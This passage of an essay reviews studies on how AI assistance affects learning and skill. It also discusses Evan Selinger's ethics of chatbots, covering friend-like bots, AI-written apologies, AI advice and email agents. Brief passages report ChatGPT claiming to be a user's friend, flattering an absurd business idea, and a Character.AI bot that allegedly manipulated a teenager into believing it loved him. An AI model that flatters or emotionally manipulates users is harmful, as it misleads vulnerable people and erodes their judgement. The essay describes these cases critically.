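Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the original study needed about 159 participants. They note that the fourth session reused earlier topics, so familiarity could have affected the results, and that the original paper gives opposite accounts of that session's quoting results in two places. Weaker connectivity might also reflect lower motivation or a different strategy. The search-engine group quoted about as well as people with no tool, which fits poorly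 with the idea that more outside help means more "cognitive debt". Stanković and colleagues see no strong evidence that using ChatGPT harmed performance itself.

Shen and Tamkin's main experiment measured learning more directly. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.74). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

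Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
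| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. But the two people in the group with the highest average also had the assistant write their code. Unlike the people who simply delegated, they then tried to understand it.

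*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports on a larger set of randomized trials, in which 1,222 people did tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved participants' results while they had it, but once it was gone, they did worse than people who had worked without it and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that instant answers teach people to expect them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) compared people's unaided performance on logic puzzles before and after a phase in which they could ask for AI help. Those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more, while the number of times they asked for help made no difference once the researchers took effort and initial ability into account. Both results fit Selinger's emphasis on effort, and the second gives little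 support to judging a tool's effect on skill by how often someone uses it.

A bad score minutes after the help ends may reflect a passing slump, but some studies tested people later. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes a randomized study by Barcaui in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT remembered less after 45 days than those who studied in traditional ways. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions testing what they had retained.

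Even these results concern people failing to learn a skill, which counts as deskilling but differs from losing one they already had. Pilots are a better example of that loss. The results also don't show how common either problem is. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and compared their online records with the rosters of supervised contests that ban AI. Two programmers can submit equally good AI-assisted work online even if only one of them has learned anything. Yao's findings are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practicing. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same measurement problem more generally. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups, while AI companies'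 usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't record whether they are learning.

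## Selinger on generative AI, and the debate around it

Selinger began writing about chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Slate published "The Delusion at the Center of the A.I. Boom" in March 2023, and The Boston Globe followed in May with "We don't want chatbots to come off as people", a title that would fit much of his writing since. In August the Globe ran "How to use ChatGPT to apologize", a co-written piece on his old subject of personal messages. The newest essay on RIT's list, from January 2026, is "Don't take advice from AI. Use it to brainstorm instead."

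### Chatbots that act like friends

Selinger sets out his view of how companies should design chatbots in *The Precautionary Approach to AI* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Two years earlier, when he raised the subject of friendship, ChatGPT had told him that a language model can't form friendships. While working on the essay, he asked Juniper, one of ChatGPT's preset voices, whether they were friends, and it replied, "Of course we are!" Selinger thinks companies build bots this way because people trust a likable product and come back to it. Unlike friends, a bot is also always available and always enthusiastic.

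Selinger wants AI systems to have only the human-like qualities they need for their core functions. ChatGPT can be pleasant, but it shouldn't claim to be anyone's friend, and it should object when a user talks to it as if it were conscious. A company that wants to add other human-like features would have to explain credibly why they help people and don't expose them to undue risk. He worries most about manipulation, and mentions Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI because she believes her teenage son died by suicide after one of its bots manipulated him into thinking it loved him.

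The rule is easy to apply to a bot that teaches algebra, which doesn't need a childhood or a favorite band, but harder to apply to a companion such as Replika, whose purpose is to seem like a friend. Selinger would have to add that some core functions are unacceptable. He also doesn't say who would judge the companies' explanations, and he ends the essay by putting his hope in the market.

Some people object that readers and filmgoers learned to live with fictional characters, so users will learn to live with bots. Selinger replies that someone watching a horror film knows the monster can't reach her. Unlike a performance of Hamlet, a conversation with a chatbot adapts to what the user says and never has to end. The user also can't see what the company behind the chatbot wants. These are good reasons to expect people to learn more slowly this time, but they don't show that people can't learn.

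### Apologizing with ChatGPT

In the apology essay, Selinger and his co-author reject the parroted apology, in which someone sends whatever the chatbot produced. But they accept ChatGPT as one source that a person can compare with others and reflect on before deciding what to say.

Suppose Tom finds out that an app wrote Maya's "thinking of you", and they quarrel. She asks ChatGPT for an apology and gets three decent sentences about regretting the hurt, valuing his trust and doing better. If she texts them to Tom as they are, she is apologizing for one message she didn't write with another. If she uses them as Selinger suggests, she compares them with what she remembers of the argument and perhaps with what a friend tells her. She may then notice what the draft gets wrong, which is mostly how it helps her. The apology is for using the app, but Tom was angrier that she had accepted his thanks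 and said nothing.

Both methods can produce the same text, because Maya might think hard about the draft and conclude that it is right as it stands. Tom couldn't tell which method she had used, and Maya might not be sure herself, since reading a fluent paragraph and agreeing with it feels a lot like reflection.

In *Losing Our Voice?*, Robbins and Blundell (2025) apply three worries from the philosopher Battisti to AI-written apologies. The sender may hide the AI's part, put in too little effort, or show too little commitment to the relationship. Battisti admits that the complaint about effort is vague, because chatbot users still have to write prompts and check and edit the results. Robbins and Blundell answer that a person can cross a line even if nobody can say exactly where it is. They also take low effort as a sign of low commitment, the inference Knauss would reject. Someone who asks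 for help because she is terrified of making things worse may be more committed than someone who dashes off an apology unaided.

### Advice from something with nothing to lose

Selinger objects to taking advice from AI because a chatbot has no stake in what it says. If a friend wrongly advises someone to leave a partner, the friend may lose that person's trust and will certainly face complaints. A therapist can lose a license for bad advice, but a chatbot faces no consequences.

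He had made a related argument two months earlier in *Seeking Existential Solidarity in the Age of AI* (2025), also on the Blog of the APA. Existential solidarity is his term for the comfort of hearing from people who know a struggle firsthand and live in fragile, mortal bodies. His example is *Love's Work*, the memoir the philosopher Gillian Rose wrote while dying of ovarian cancer. ChatGPT easily produced an aphorism about love that resembles her best lines. Selinger grants that such words can ring true and even comfort people, but they don't come from someone who has loved or lost anyone. He thinks fiction is different, since Dickens, for example, drew on his own misery as a child factory worker.

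The same essay suggests a limit to the argument about advice. Selinger tried a chatbot that imitates the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, and it recommended giving to charities that evaluators have checked for impact. He says this advice is as convincing or as flawed as the reasoning behind it, whoever gives it. So an adviser's lack of a stake matters less when Maya can check the reasons herself than when she has to take someone's word.

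Having a stake can also make advice worse, as with a friend who never liked Tom or the company that wants Maya to keep her subscription. Selinger once told ChatGPT that he was excited about starting a company to sell excrement on a stick. It replied that the idea "might be brilliant" and offered a marketing plan. Developers could train a chatbot to flatter less, but it would still have nothing to lose, so flattery and the missing stake are separate problems.

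The philosopher Carissa Véliz comes close to Selinger's view in the Harvard Gazette's *If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring* (2026). She says that nobody on the other side of the screen cares about you, and that other people's frustration is useful feedback. If a friend sighs when Maya tells the story of the quarrel for the third time, Maya can tell that she is repeating herself. Chatbot users may not mind going without this feedback. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* mentions a study in which people rated chatbots' answers to moral quandaries highly for trustworthiness.

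Brainstorming avoids much of this, because nobody has to vouch for a list of possibilities if the reader judges them. If Maya asks, "Should I apologize, or is Tom overreacting?", she is requesting advice. She could instead ask for five reasons why Tom might be upset and test each against what she knows about him.

But the chatbot has only Maya's side of the story. If she didn't mention that she had accepted Tom's thanks, the list may leave it out, and if the first item is that he is worried about his father, she may stop reading there. Haupt (2026), in *This Simple Rule Can Keep AI From Doing All Your Thinking*, relays the advice to write down three ideas before asking, to avoid fixating on the AI's suggestions. Maya's own three might well include the thanks she accepted. But this doesn't help if she then asks which of the five reasons is most likely, because she is asking for advice again.

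### What has changed since 2014

Selinger still thinks the worth of some words depends on the person behind them. He also still accepts help that leads people to do the work themselves, as he did with "social training wheels".

Selinger has become more relaxed about suggestions. In 2014 he was horrified by a keyboard that offered the next word, but he now accepts a chatbot that offers a whole apology, provided the user reflects on it. His old point about nudges applies to both, and a good-enough paragraph is even more tempting than a good-enough word because writing a better one takes longer. One could defend the difference on the grounds that a person who asks for a draft has at least stopped to think about apologizing, while the keyboard interrupts her mid-sentence.

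The person who loses out has also changed. With BroApp it was the girlfriend, who received affection the sender hadn't felt at the time, but with AI advice it is the user, and there may be no insincere person involved. Selinger co-wrote an article on AI and empathy in medicine, which RIT announced in *Selinger co-publishes article on ethics of empathetic AI in medicine* (2025). Both problems can arise there, since a patient needs sound advice and also wants the doctor to care.

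### The Vanderbilt letter

In February 2023, after a shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University sent its students a letter of support that ChatGPT had written. Many people were upset, and the administration apologized. In *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, Weirich (2023) asks what the administration had to apologize for, since the letter was neither insincere nor badly worded. Administrators normally write such letters by looking up similar ones and adapting them, which is not so different from what ChatGPT does.

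Weirich doesn't think the lack of a human author is the main problem. A teenager's apology written by his mother has a human author, and so does a love letter recycled from one the sender wrote to an ex. Both recipients could reasonably feel let down, because nobody did the work with them in mind. Weirich argues that writing a thank-you note is itself an act of appreciation, so the note loses some of its meaning when the sender skips the writing. This is very close to Selinger's view, though Weirich doesn't mention him.

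In *ChatGPT's Apocalypse Already Happened*, an essay for Amherst College's student newspaper, Sam Spratford quotes Selinger's 2015 warning that with predictive text "we give others more algorithm and less of ourselves". Spratford treats ChatGPT as the next step in a process that began with phones.

### Masley's list and the reply

The blogger Andy Masley is much less worried about outsourcing in general. He rejects what he calls the lump of cognition fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of thinking to do, so that whatever machines take over leaves less for people. Thinking often creates more to think about. Even so, he lists cases in which handing over a task is bad:

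- It builds tacit knowledge that you will need later.
- It expresses "care and presence for someone else".
- It is a valuable experience in itself.
- Faking it would be deceptive.
- Getting it right is vitally important, and you don't fully trust the helper.

The second item could have come from Selinger. In *Outsourcing thinking*, a reply from January 2026, a Norwegian blogger was surprised to agree with nearly the whole list, but thinks these cases cover far more of life than Masley supposes. The blogger doesn't mention Selinger either. Masley's example of deception is a dating app, where people want to know what you are really like. The blogger extends this to personal communication in general and to public writing under a person's name. The blogger also counts planning a vacation as a valuable experience, and says even dull project administration gives a researcher the knowledge to make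 larger decisions later.

The reply's best example is about learning jazz piano. The blogger wanted to improvise but kept playing the same riffs, until a tutor explained that good improvisers learn many existing tunes by heart and draw on them. Here the dull work of memorizing plainly helps with the interesting work of improvising. The vacation example is less convincing, since some people enjoy comparing train times and others don't. And if almost every task belongs on the list, the list no longer helps anyone choose. Even if people lose something whenever they automate a task, as the blogger says, the loss may still be worth it.

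Breunig (2026), a heavy user of AI, writes in *Using AI Without Losing Your Humanity* that he sometimes hesitates and asks whether he is okay with forgetting how to do a task. He doesn't mind losing his handwriting, but he cares a little more about being able to find his way. His question helps with the first item on Masley's list but not the second, because someone who writes excellent love letters can still let his partner down by having ChatGPT write one.

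### People who struggle to write

A second-language writer may know exactly what she wants to tell her landlord or mother-in-law and still sound stiff or accidentally rude. Without AI help, she may send a message that misrepresents her, or send nothing. If she supplies the meaning and checks that the result matches it, the software has arguably brought the text closer to what she intended.

*Outsourcing thinking* gives two answers to this. The first is that changing the phrasing changes the message, because meaning and expression usually can't be separated. But a clumsy phrase changes the message too. The second is that a writer who leaves the phrasing to a model doesn't develop her own voice. This assumes that she wants to become a better writer in that language and has the time. The blogger concedes that AI seems useful for fighting an insurance company, and that some people may truly need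 the crutch, the word Knauss accepted for Romantimatic.

Practice may not remove the difficulty for some disabled people. Weirich points out that a taboo on visible formulas disadvantages neurodivergent people, who may find explicit social scripts easier to work with. Weirich adds that someone who can't find words good enough for the recipient may seek help out of care. A machine's first draft could also spare someone who would be retraumatized by writing about grief. Selinger describes how Rose, who struggled with dyslexia as a child, came to take pride in her command of language. While her pride is a reason to leave people free to struggle, it hardly justifies requiring them to. Selinger's exception for apologies allows such writers to get help, as long as they decide what the message should say.

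### How common this is, and what agents add

Robert Lynch, an anthropologist and schoolteacher, writes in the Washington Monthly that 57 percent of participants in a November 2025 Brookings Institution survey had used generative AI for personal communication. That figure doesn't separate people who had a whole message written for them from those who wanted help with a sentence. In partnership with OpenAI, David Deming of Harvard and his co-authors studied 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They found that 73 percent of the conversations had nothing to do with work, and that people most often wanted practical advice (WBUR, 2025). Robbins and Blundell cite a January 2024 survey in which 33 percent of American men aged 18 to 34 and 14 percent of women that age had asked ChatGPT for relationship advice.

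Widespread use of these tools also affects people who don't use them. Robbins and Blundell expect readers to start doubting messages that people wrote themselves, much as Frischmann and Selinger worried about the combined effect of small, sensible choices. Lynch, who reaches conclusions like Selinger's without naming him, complains about a "personalized" 4,500-word email from his financial advisor. He thinks ChatGPT wrote it in seconds, and he would have needed 45 minutes to read it.

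A chatbot user still has to ask for the text and send it. An AI agent with access to her email account can do both for her. If Maya has an agent draft a note to Tom and wait for her approval, her position is roughly the same as it was with ChatGPT, except that the agent may also have noticed the occasion for her. If the agent sends the note without her approval, she has no chance to compare and reflect, and Danaher's doubt about taking credit for unread words fully applies. The distinction between brainstorming and advice also disappears, because the agent picks an option and acts on it.

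Selinger wanted to protect people who use bots when he demanded that the bots disclose what they are. Tom would need that disclosure more than Maya does, because he hasn't chosen to use one. He might also have his own agent, which could answer Maya's, and Tom and Maya could then find a week of affectionate email in their accounts that neither had read.
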